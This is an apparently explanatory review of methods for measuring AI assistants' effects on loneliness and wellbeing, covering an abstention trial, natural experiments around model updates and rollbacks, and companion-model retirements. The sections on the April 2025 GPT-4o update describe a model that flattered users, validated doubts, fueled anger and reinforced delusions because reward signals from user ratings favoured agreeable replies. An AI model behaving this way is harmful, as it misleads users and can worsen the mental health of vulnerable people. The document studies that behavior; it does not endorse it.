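In an experiment run between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. People who kept to the longer break earned an $80 bonus, and people who kept to the shorter one earned $5.71, the same daily rate. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the team relied on participants to report that themselves.

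After two weeks, the long-break group was less lonely than the control group by 0.10 SD (p = 0.03). That is about 1 point on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale if scores vary as much as those of the Iranian students in section one. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02), with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.29. The intervals overlap too much to tell whether the effect grew.

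Participants on the long break also saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change detectably during or after the break. But the margins of error at the follow-up were about 0.14 SD for emotional state and 0.13 SD for wellbeing, so the trial could easily have missed effects as large as the one on loneliness.

Among 172 people on the long break who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use was lower in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it. They may have been less lonely at the follow-up because they were still using AI less, so the result does not necessarily mean that a break has lasting benefits.

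#### How firm the loneliness result is

The team recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the one they found. When a trial is too small for the effect it studies, its significant results tend to be exaggerated. With a margin of error of 0.09 SD, only estimates larger than 0.09 are significant. If the true effect were 0.05, every significant estimate in the right direction would overstate it by at least 80%. Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, and a strict correction for testing four would require a p-value below 0.0125.

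Zhao and colleagues also changed their main analysis. They had planned to compare the two groups' final scores, adjusted for starting scores. Instead, they used a statistical model that includes the surveys taken during the break, which makes better use of the data. They report that a version of the planned comparison gave estimates of similar size and direction.

Participants who had gone ten days without AI and were asked again how lonely they felt could probably guess what the researchers expected. The control group's one-day break was partly meant to disguise the study's purpose, but people whose break had ended long before had less reason to think it had changed their lives. OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not make its product look good.

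#### Recipes and brainstorming

According to Dolan, about 85% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection, so the result is mostly about practical use. In written comments, some participants said they had turned to other people for help they would normally have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace these small exchanges even when users aren't looking for company.

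The increase in socializing supports this explanation. The team's exploratory analysis adds little. It suggests that changes in socializing and social satisfaction may account for some of the fall in loneliness, but both changed after the assignment, so it has the same weakness as Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation in section three.

The French experiment is consistent with this result, since people asked to start daily personal conversations with an AI became lonelier. The two trials also have different weaknesses. Being asked to discuss one's worries might cause loneliness regardless of the AI, but the trial that asked people to stop using ChatGPT doesn't have this problem. The trials still support each other only loosely, because one added personal conversations and the other mostly removed practical ones.

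Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that support contact between people. That may be a good idea, but it depends on how an assistant's behavior affects its users, which their trial did not measure. To measure that effect, researchers would need to randomly assign some users an assistant that suggests asking a friend or colleague.

### Who took the money

The team screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it as their main assistant, and spend at least 15 minutes a day on it. They also had to use Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of those screened, 2,895 would accept that payment and 1,250 met all the conditions.

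The payment excludes the people most attached to ChatGPT. Someone who talks to it every night because she has nobody else might refuse $40, and so might a programmer who would lose more than that in a morning without it. The 15-minute rule excludes light users. The estimate therefore applies to regular users who are willing to give up ChatGPT for $40, and the effect might even be in the opposite direction for people who depend on it. Researchers could offer randomly chosen amounts, such as $40, $100 or $300 a week, and check whether the effect differs among people who agree only at the higher amounts. That would be expensive, and the largest payments might themselves affect wellbeing.

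Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. The effect of using AI may build up over the years, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in their jobs, age or living arrangements. The team balanced the treatment and control groups on account age before the break, so random assignment supports a causal reading of the effect among long-standing users. It doesn't establish why the effect differed between long-standing and newer users, because people chose when to open their accounts.

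#### Keeping to the break

Among those who finished the study, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the control group kept to their break completely. Including dropouts, 306 people were assigned to the long break, and 214 of them (70%) are known to have finished the study and kept to their break completely.

The 0.10 SD figure compares people by assigned group, so it includes those who slipped. If those people had used AI as usual, the effect of stopping would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 SD, using the complier effect from section four. But a single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation, so someone who sent one on day 12 would count as having slipped despite mostly doing without AI. The true effect is probably between 0.10 and 0.12 SD.

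### When more of one group finishes

The most serious problem with the trial is uneven dropout. In the long-break group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the survey after two weeks, compared with 237 of 319 controls (74.3%). The controls' one-day break was supposed to keep dropout similar in the two groups. It may have failed because controls had little left to earn once their day was over, while people on the long break could still lose an $80 bonus.

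Equal dropout in both groups can also cause bias, but a gap of almost 12 points shows that the assignment itself affected who finished. The long-break group probably kept some people whose counterparts in the control group left. If those extra people were less lonely than average, the long-break group would look less lonely even if giving up AI had no effect on loneliness.

#### Lee bounds

Economists often handle uneven dropout by calculating the most it could have changed the result. David Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009) applied this method to Job Corps, a US job-training program. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have a job, and training may affect who gets one. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues could observe final loneliness only for people who finished, and the assignment affected who did.

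Lee bounds rest on an assumption called monotonicity, which is that the assignment affects dropout in only one direction. As the World Bank puts it in an explanation on its Development Impact blog, everyone who responded in the control group would also have responded if treated. The 263 long-break finishers then include people who would have finished in either group, and extra people who finished only because they were in the long-break group. The share of extra people is:

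(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 = 13.6%, or about 36 of the 263

Removing these 36 people would make the groups comparable again, but nobody knows who they are. The method therefore calculates the effect twice, once without the 36 loneliest finishers and once without the 36 least lonely. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have finished in either group must lie between the two results. *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, the earlier paper in which Lee proposed the method, shows that these are the tightest bounds consistent with the data under the method's assumption.

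If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives the change in the average when the top or bottom 13.6% is removed:

φ(1.10) / (1 − 0.136) = 0.218 / 0.864 = 0.25 SD

13.6% of people fall above 1.10 on the curve, and φ is the curve's height at that point. The possible change is 2.5 times the estimated effect.

Researchers can narrow the range by adjusting for loneliness at the start. They subtract the score predicted by each person's starting loneliness from their final score, then trim based on the difference, which varies less than the final score. The right-hand column below assumes a correlation of 0.85 between starting and final scores, which is high but plausible over three weeks.

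| Long-break finishers removed | Effect without adjustment (SD) | Effect with adjustment (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| The 13.6% with the highest scores | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| The 13.6% with the lowest scores | +0.15 | +0.03 |

Even with the adjustment, dropout alone could account for the whole effect. The correlation would have to be above about 0.92 to rule out an effect of zero, and sampling error would widen the range of possible effects.

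#### The team's own checks

Zhao and colleagues handled dropout in two other ways. In their main model, they used everyone's available answers, including those of people who left partway through, and assumed the missing answers were missing at random. Under this assumption, people who left would have scored about the same as people who stayed and had the same recorded answers and characteristics. They also weighted each finisher by one divided by her estimated chance of finishing, so someone with a 50% chance counts twice, to stand in for a similar person who left. The weighted estimates were close to the main ones.

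These checks make some simple explanations unlikely. For instance, if controls who reported loneliness in the first survey had dropped out more often, the weights should have corrected for it. But both methods depend on what the team recorded. Neither could correct for a control participant who stopped answering surveys because their partner left in the second week.

Lee bounds cover that case, but they assume the worst about all 36 people. Dropout could account for the entire 0.10 SD only if the extra finishers were about 0.74 SD less lonely than the other long-break finishers, after adjusting for starting scores. That gap would be very large for three weeks, so dropout probably did not produce the whole effect, although it could well have produced a third of it.

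Monotonicity may also be false. A participant who felt miserable without ChatGPT might have left the study when assigned the long break, but would have finished it if assigned a single day off. If this happened, the bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true effect, and the trial lost some of the people whom abstention hurt most. It is better to prevent uneven dropout, for example by paying both groups a large bonus for the final survey, separate from the reward for abstaining.

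### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The design comes from research on social media. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists published an experiment in 2020 in which people stopped using Facebook, and a larger team reused key parts of it before that year's US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., working paper 2025, journal version 2026) reports the results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

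Leaving Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven earlier, much smaller experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.47. The smaller effect in the larger social media trial is some reason to expect that a larger AI experiment would also find a smaller effect than Zhao and colleagues did, although the social media trial did not measure loneliness.

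The experiment's size made dropout much less of a threat. About 10% of the Facebook sample dropped out, and the groups' dropout rates differed by about 2 percentage points. Trimming for a gap that small moves an average by only about 0.05 SD before any adjustment, and Allcott and colleagues found that their Lee bounds for the Facebook effect excluded zero. But recruitment was no more representative, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment.

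The team also used its data to check the methods in section two. They calculated what they would have concluded if they had ignored the random assignment and either compared heavier users with lighter ones or followed the same people over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign, and the researchers could not have predicted the direction of the bias.

In the 2020 experiment, participants reported spending much of the time they saved on offline activities. The later team tracked some participants' phones and found that people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because they spent most of the difference on other apps. Those who left Instagram had no detectable drop in total app time. This matters for Zhao and colleagues' explanation because their evidence that people socialized more also comes from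 participants' own reports. Phone records of calls, messages and time on other apps would show how much of the time away from ChatGPT went to other people.

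## Model updates and rollbacks as natural experiments

Model updates can help show which version of an assistant is better for its users, because they change the assistant's behavior while people keep using it. An experiment that pays people to stop using ChatGPT cannot make that comparison. Updates are also frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The hard part is estimating how users would have felt without the update.

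### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series compares an outcome after an event with the level and trend projected from before it. For a group's average loneliness each week, the model is:

loneliness in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × after × weeks since the update + other influences

Here "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ are the level and trend before the update, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Suppose average loneliness rises by 0.1 points a week for ten weeks, from 40.0 to 40.9, and then reaches 42.0 in the week of an update. The old trend would have reached 41.0 that week, so the jump is 1 point. Subtracting the ten-week average of 40.45 would have given 1.55, because that difference includes the rise that began before the update.

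*Large Language Lovers* (2026) analyzed daily posts in r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit forum about AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, using a model with separate terms for the jump and the trend. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used a related method to test whether updates to GPT models narrowed the range of concepts in heavy users' conversations. All six versions of the analysis pointed to a narrowing, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

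This design does not separate the effects of the update from those of anything else that began in the same week, such as a news story or the start of a university term. A long series of earlier data helps researchers account for events that recur every year, but not for one-off events.

### Subtracting a comparison group

Difference-in-differences deals with shared events by subtracting the change among people whom the update did not reach. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, set out the formula and its assumptions. In words, the formula is:

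effect on the exposed group = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose a company updates its assistant for one group of users, leaves another group on the old version, and later withdraws the update. It measures both groups' loneliness three times on the 20-to-80 scale:

| | Before the update | During the update | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 42 | 44 | 42.5 |
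| Unexposed group | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Gap | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |

The two estimates are:

- update: (44 − 42) − (40.5 − 40) = +1.5
- rollback: (42.5 − 44) − (40.5 − 40.5) = −1.5

The exposed group's loneliness rose by 2 points during the update, but the unexposed group's also rose by 0.5, so the update accounts for 1.5 points. This conclusion is more convincing because the gap closed when the company restored the old version. The gap would probably not have closed if the exposed group had been growing lonelier for an unrelated reason, such as rising unemployment where its members live.

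#### Parallel trends

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. Renson and Westreich show that this is equivalent to assuming that selection bias stays constant. The exposed group was 2 points lonelier before the update, so the calculation assumes that it would have stayed 2 points lonelier without the update. It also assumes that nobody reacts in advance. If users heard about the update early and worried about it, their "before" scores would already include part of its effect.

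Whether trends are parallel can depend on the units. Suppose the share of people who are severely lonely rises from 10% to 14% in the exposed group and from 4% to 6% in the unexposed group. If we compare changes in percentage points, the update added 2 points. If we compare proportional changes, the unexposed group's share grew by half, and the same growth would have taken the exposed group to 15%, so the update reduced severe loneliness by 1 point. Renson and Westreich point out that there is usually no logical reason to prefer one scale, and argue that difference-in-differences deserves no extra credibility just because people call it a natural experiment. The problem is smaller when the groups start out alike, as in the rollback example, where both calculations give about 1.5.

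#### Event-study checks

Researchers with more than one measurement from before the update can partly check for parallel trends with an event study, which takes the gap between the groups in each week and subtracts the gap in the last week before the update. If the gaps in the three weeks before the update were 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, the results for those weeks would be +0.1, −0.1 and 0. If the gap then rose to 3.5 during the update and returned to 2.0 after the rollback, the results would be +1.5 and 0.

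Values near zero before the update support the assumption. If the earlier gaps had been 0.5, 1.25 and 2.0, the gap would already have been widening by 0.75 points a week, and half of the apparent effect would probably have happened anyway. In a small study, though, random noise can hide such a trend. An event study also can't detect another cause that began on the day of the update.

### Departures, publicity and lasting effects

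Even a rise and fall of exactly 1.5 points could be misleading. Suppose the update did make people lonelier, and then 7.5% of the exposed group, whose scores averaged 62.5, stopped using the assistant before the last survey. The average for everyone else would be 42.5, so loneliness would appear to fall after the rollback even if nobody felt better. To avoid this, the company would have to keep surveying people who leave and count them in their original group.

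Publicity is harder to deal with because it may start and end when the update does. A person who reads that her assistant has been flattering its users may feel foolish, or doubt the comfort it gave her. If the coverage upsets mainly the exposed group and fades after the rollback, it could produce both estimates even if the update itself had no effect.

The timing of a rollback may also depend on the outcome. Companies tend to withdraw an update when complaints are at their worst, and better weeks tend to follow unusually bad ones. If 1 point of the exposed group's average of 44 was due to chance, the average would probably have fallen to about 43 even if the company had kept the update.

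A rollback may not reveal lasting harm. If the updated assistant encouraged people to end friendships, restoring the old version would not repair those friendships. The exposed group might stay at 44, and a researcher who studied only the rollback would conclude that the update had no effect.

A rollback can also make people who liked the update feel worse because they miss it. If removing the harmful behavior lowers loneliness by 1.5 points but missing the new version raises it by 1, the estimated effect of the rollback is a drop of only 0.5 points. A rollback that seems to do little is therefore weak evidence that the update was harmless.

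### Releasing an update in random order

Companies often release an update gradually, which is called a staggered rollout. If the company chooses the order at random, comparing users who already have the update with those still waiting is a true experiment. Renson and Westreich note that random assignment makes parallel trends hold on any scale, but it also makes difference-in-differences unnecessary, since comparing the groups' later scores is enough. Publicity is less of a problem because both groups see the same news, although the news may have more effect on users who have the new version.

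If paying users or particular countries get the update first, the comparison again depends on parallel trends. Paying users may rely on the assistant more than other users or have different jobs, and their wellbeing may change for different reasons.

A long rollout can also show how effects develop, because some people will have had the update for longer than others. But researchers should not use people who already have the update as a comparison group for people who have just received it. Suppose the update adds 1 point of loneliness for each week of exposure. One group gets it at the start of week 1 and another at the start of week 3. During week 3, loneliness rises by 1 point in both groups, so subtracting one change from the other gives zero, even though the update caused both increases.

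Researchers can avoid this by estimating effects separately for each group and period, using people who have not yet received the update as the comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a method, developed by Callaway and Sant'Anna, to study how an AI tool affected petitions. The same approach would work for wellbeing if a company had measured it repeatedly.

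### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known rollback of an assistant's personality followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
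|---|---|
| Thursday, 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, 27 April, late at night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday, 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI trains its models partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update combined changes to how the company used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

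OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared material, generally looked good, though some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the update. According to four employees cited in Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users were also more likely to return to this version daily. OpenAI released the update because of these positive signals.

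That A/B test was probably the best chance to learn how the update affected wellbeing. Companies normally choose the users in such tests at random, so OpenAI could have asked people with the old and new versions how lonely or low they felt and compared the answers. By the calculation in section four, about 3,100 responses would have been enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, provided the test ran long enough for such an effect to develop. Instead, the company measured approval and use, which flattery can increase without improving wellbeing.

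Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a measure of users' wellbeing, and no published study appears to have measured it before, during and after the update. The available signs of harm are indirect. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* reports that monthly views of a psychiatrist's article about chatbots and delusions rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and news coverage of the subject had increased sharply. The increase in views is therefore better evidence of public attention than of the mental health of people who used ChatGPT that weekend.

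A wellbeing study of the rollback would also have missed any harm that both versions caused, because it would have compared a very sycophantic assistant with a somewhat less sycophantic one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

#### A few days of exposure and a two-week questionnaire

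Most users had the new version for about four days, which is too short for most wellbeing questionnaires, and the revised system prompt had softened it for part of that time. The WHO-5 covers fourteen days, so for someone who answered it on 29 April, only about four of those days fell during the update. If answers reflect an average over the period, an effect of 0.10 SD on each of the four days would change the total by about 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 12 times as many people, or 38,000 instead of 3,100. By mid-May, the questionnaire would cover only days after the rollback, so it could detect only lasting effects. A scale covering a month would dilute the effect about twice as much as the WHO-5.

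Asking people each evening about that day's mood or loneliness would work better, because researchers could separate the days with the new version from the days before and after. They would still need to account for the weekend, when many people's moods and routines change. They could compare the weekend of the update with earlier weekends, both for ChatGPT users and for a comparison group.

OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't proactively announced the update, so nobody outside the company could have recruited participants in time to measure their mood beforehand. A standing panel of users who answer a short question every day could catch the next unannounced update, but it would show only the immediate effect.

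### When everyone gets the update at once

The April update reached all users within about a day. The rollback reached free users first and paying users later the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A gap of a few hours is too short to measure a change in wellbeing, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own plans. Researchers would have needed a comparison group whose assistant had not changed.

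#### Users of other assistants

People who used Claude or Gemini that weekend went through the same season and world events as ChatGPT users. But they had chosen a different product, and their loneliness may follow a different trend. For example, if a larger share of ChatGPT users are students, late April exams could raise loneliness among ChatGPT users, and that rise could look like an effect of the update.

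People can also move between the groups. Some ChatGPT users who disliked the new version may have switched to Claude for a few days, which would put some of the people the update upset most into the comparison group. Researchers can prevent this by classifying people by the assistant they mainly used in the month before the update. They also have to check that the other companies did not release updates of their own.

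#### Developers who kept an old version

Developers who use OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API) can often pin their software to a dated version of a model, so that it doesn't change when ChatGPT does. These developers are a poor comparison group because many use the model for work, and few are likely to confide in it through the API. People who use a companion app built on a pinned version would be a closer match, but they have chosen a product with its own persona and may be lonelier than most ChatGPT users.

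A model may also behave differently in the API than in ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both with 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played a trusting user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or similar ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. GPT-4o's harmful behavior scored 12.7 per reply in the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT.

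The API version can change as well. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's results from August, obtained through an API address that always points to the current chat model. In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior, but in October helpful behavior was more common by a similar margin. The assistant would therefore have changed for a comparison group that used this address.

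#### People who used ChatGPT more or less

Researchers could compare heavy ChatGPT users with light users, since an update can hardly affect someone who rarely opens the program. If loneliness rose by 2 points among heavy users after an update and by 0.5 among light users, the estimated extra effect on heavy users would be 1.5 points. The full effect on heavy users would be larger if the update also made light users lonelier.

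But loneliness may change differently among heavy users even without an update, because they are often lonelier to begin with. They may also pay more attention to news about ChatGPT. Researchers should classify people by their use before the update, because the new version seems to have brought people back more often, and someone who became a heavy user during that weekend may have done so because the weekend was going badly.

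Each of these comparison groups differs from ordinary ChatGPT users in its own way, so similar estimates from all of them would make selection a less likely explanation than an estimate from only one would.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Without wellbeing surveys, researchers can look for signs of an update's effects in what users write. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts made on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The study used a machine-learning method to find recurring topics, had an AI model label the posts, and tracked each topic's share of posts over time.

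Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise more steeply around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

To find such turning points, Dai and colleagues fitted a line that can bend at model releases:

share of posts on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

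Here τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in slope at that date. The team repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and reported a turning point only if it appeared in at least half of the resamples. The May 2024 turning point met this threshold for both topics.

This is a simplified interrupted time series with no comparison group, and Dai and colleagues say they are not making a formal causal claim. The trend line could bend only at one of twelve major release dates. If the posts had started to increase in April or June 2024 for some other reason, the method might still have placed the bend at GPT-4o's release. One possible cause is ChatGPT's memory feature, released in April 2024.

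The share of posts on a topic also doesn't measure how the people posting are doing. People post about what seems new or moving, and around half of each day's posts come from people who haven't posted in the forum before, so the trend partly reflects who decided to post. Some of the increase may reflect benefits. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact on the writer's life, the share concerning mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards. The study is good evidence that emotional use became a more common subject around that time, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o made its users better or worse off.

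The main analysis also could not have captured the April 2025 episode well. Dai and colleagues averaged the data over 30 days to study long-term change, which would reduce a four-day spike to less than a seventh of its height. Daily figures would show the spike, but many posts that weekend were probably complaints about the update, so researchers would have to separate people's comments about ChatGPT from comments about their own lives.

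### Measuring the first stage

Researchers can use an update to study the effect of a behavior only if the update changed that behavior. The first stage here is how much the assistant's behavior changed, whereas in section four it was how much a prompt or request changed people's use of an assistant. If a new model is as warm as the old one, finding no change in wellbeing after the switch is not evidence about how warmth affects wellbeing.

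*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports a test of this kind, done after users protested the retirement of GPT-4o and said that newer models had lost its empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and loneliness, each with ten user messages. The team ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

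| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but two other differences were. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and somewhat more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Some differences in individual conversations were much larger than the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

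The result for empathy is less certain than the paper's title suggests. All three models scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for differences, and the system prompt told every model to be warm. The scores came from a product made by a company one of the researchers founded, and no human raters checked them. The team also ran the tests through the API and used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, so the tests may not represent what most GPT-4o users received in its place.

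Users may also have been missing GPT-4o's sycophancy, which the empathy score did not measure. Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT interface itself and found that sycophancy fell from 1.66 per reply with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Reinforcement of delusions fell from 3.57 to 1.06. A person who enjoyed GPT-4o's praise might well describe losing it as a loss of empathy. If both sets of results are right, researchers could learn something about sycophancy from a wellbeing study of this switch, but very little about empathy.

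Even then, it would be hard to attribute a change in wellbeing to sycophancy alone. The newer models also differed in how they handled crises and gave advice, and either difference could affect users' wellbeing, which would violate the exclusion restriction from section four. As with warmth and flattery in section three, a study of the switch can estimate only the combined effect of everything that changed.

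Measuring the first stage through the API instead of in ChatGPT would also distort the result. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues' overall score for harmful behavior fell by 5.1 in ChatGPT but by 10.8 in the API. Suppose the change in ChatGPT lowered its users' loneliness by 1 point. The effect would be 1 / 5.1, or about 0.20 points of loneliness per point of harmful behavior. A researcher who used the API scores would divide by 10.8 and get 0.09, less than half the true figure.

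Behavior tests cost much less than wellbeing studies, so researchers can use them to decide which updates are worth studying. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more of it over time. Sycophancy can still change sharply from one version to the next without an overall trend, and those changes are the most useful natural experiments. But the study tested models through their APIs and rated only their first replies, so researchers would need to confirm any large change in the products people use. None of these tests covers the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Measuring how that version behaved would now require a saved copy of the model and the system prompts it ran with.

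## Retired models and lost access as natural experiments

If users become lonelier after a company retires a model, they may miss the old model, or the replacement may be worse for them. More notice or a longer transition could help people who miss the old model, but if the replacement is worse, the company needs to fix it.

### Separating loss from replacement

For people who had the old model, the effect of a retirement has two parts:

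effect of the retirement = behavior effect of the new model compared with the old one + loss effect

Suppose a company retires a warm model, and researchers know the average loneliness of four otherwise similar groups on the 20-to-80 scale:

| | Using the old model | Using the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Had the old model for a year | 42 | 47 |
| Joined a month ago | 43 | 44 |

People who join after the retirement have nothing to miss, so the 1-point difference between the two groups of newcomers is the behavior effect. The long-time users differ by 5 points, so the remaining 4 points are the loss effect.

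Researchers could fill in the bottom row by surveying newcomers a month after they join, both before and after the retirement. But a model known for its warmth may attract lonely people, and fewer of them may join once it is retired. The later newcomers would then be less lonely when they joined, which could hide the harm from a worse replacement. Long-time users may also have stayed because the old model suited them especially well. If the new model is 3 points worse for them but only 1 point worse for newcomers, the subtraction wrongly counts 2 points as loss.

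To fill in the top row, some long-time users have to keep the old model while others lose it. Companies sometimes offer legacy access, but the people who accept it are probably the most attached. The company should therefore choose at random who gets the offer, and researchers should compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, as in any encouragement design. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a possible substitute for random offers. Organizations such as universities can turn on some older models for a limited time, so the choice doesn't depend on how lonely a particular student is. But GPT-4o, whose removal users protested most, is no longer available this way, so this comparison can't measure the effect of losing it.

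An offer of legacy access may also affect people who never use it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made the companion cold and rejecting or left it the same. Half the participants also read that they could return to the original. Among those who imagined a cold companion, this option lowered expected mourning from 51 to 39 on a 100-point scale. Among those whose companion hadn't changed, it raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. These are predictions about an imagined event, but they suggest the offer could violate the exclusion restriction.

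Time since the retirement may also help separate the loss effect from the behavior effect, because people probably stop missing a model eventually, while the new model's behavior affects them for as long as they use it. If the loss effect starts at 4 points and halves every four weeks, the total effect in the example falls from 5 points to 3 after four weeks, 2 after eight and 1.5 after twelve. It then approaches the behavior effect of 1 point.

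This works only if the behavior effect stays constant. A model that gradually draws people away from their friends would do more harm each month, which could cancel out users' fading sense of loss. The company may also keep changing the replacement model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) collected reactions to GPT-4o's removal for only 48 hours because OpenAI was updating GPT-5 without public documentation, and later reactions might have been to a different version.

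### Do and colleagues' 30 disruptions

Most research on these losses describes what users went through. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that people whose AI relationships ended through updates, safety measures or shutdowns reported grief comparable to that of losing a person. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 to estimate the size of such reactions across many events. They started from 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, searched for news of changes, and ran a second search for services that had shut down.

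In 11 of the 30 events, the company withdrew a service, model or character. In the rest, users could still reach the companion in some form, but the company had changed the model, removed a feature, restricted how much or what people could discuss, or closed one way of reaching it. The researchers also rated every event as high or low on four risks:

- The change removed or substantially restricted something that sustained the relationship (22 events).
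- It directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children (9 events).
- The company didn't explain it adequately beforehand (20 events).
- The company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations (22 events).

#### The model

Nineteen events had a clear starting date and an active enough forum to analyze. Do and colleagues collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Automated classifiers flagged posts for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression, and a word list scored the emotional tone of language about grief. For each outcome, the team fitted a version of the interrupted time series from section six:

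level on day t of event i = platform's usual level + event's own difference + βᵢ × t + λᵢ × control forums + θᵢ × after + ψᵢ × after × t

Day 0 is the start of the disruption, βᵢ is the earlier trend, θᵢ is the immediate jump and ψᵢ is the change in trend. The control forums, which cover movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for wider changes in what people write online. For the flagged posts, the level is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of flagged posts divided by the number of unflagged posts.

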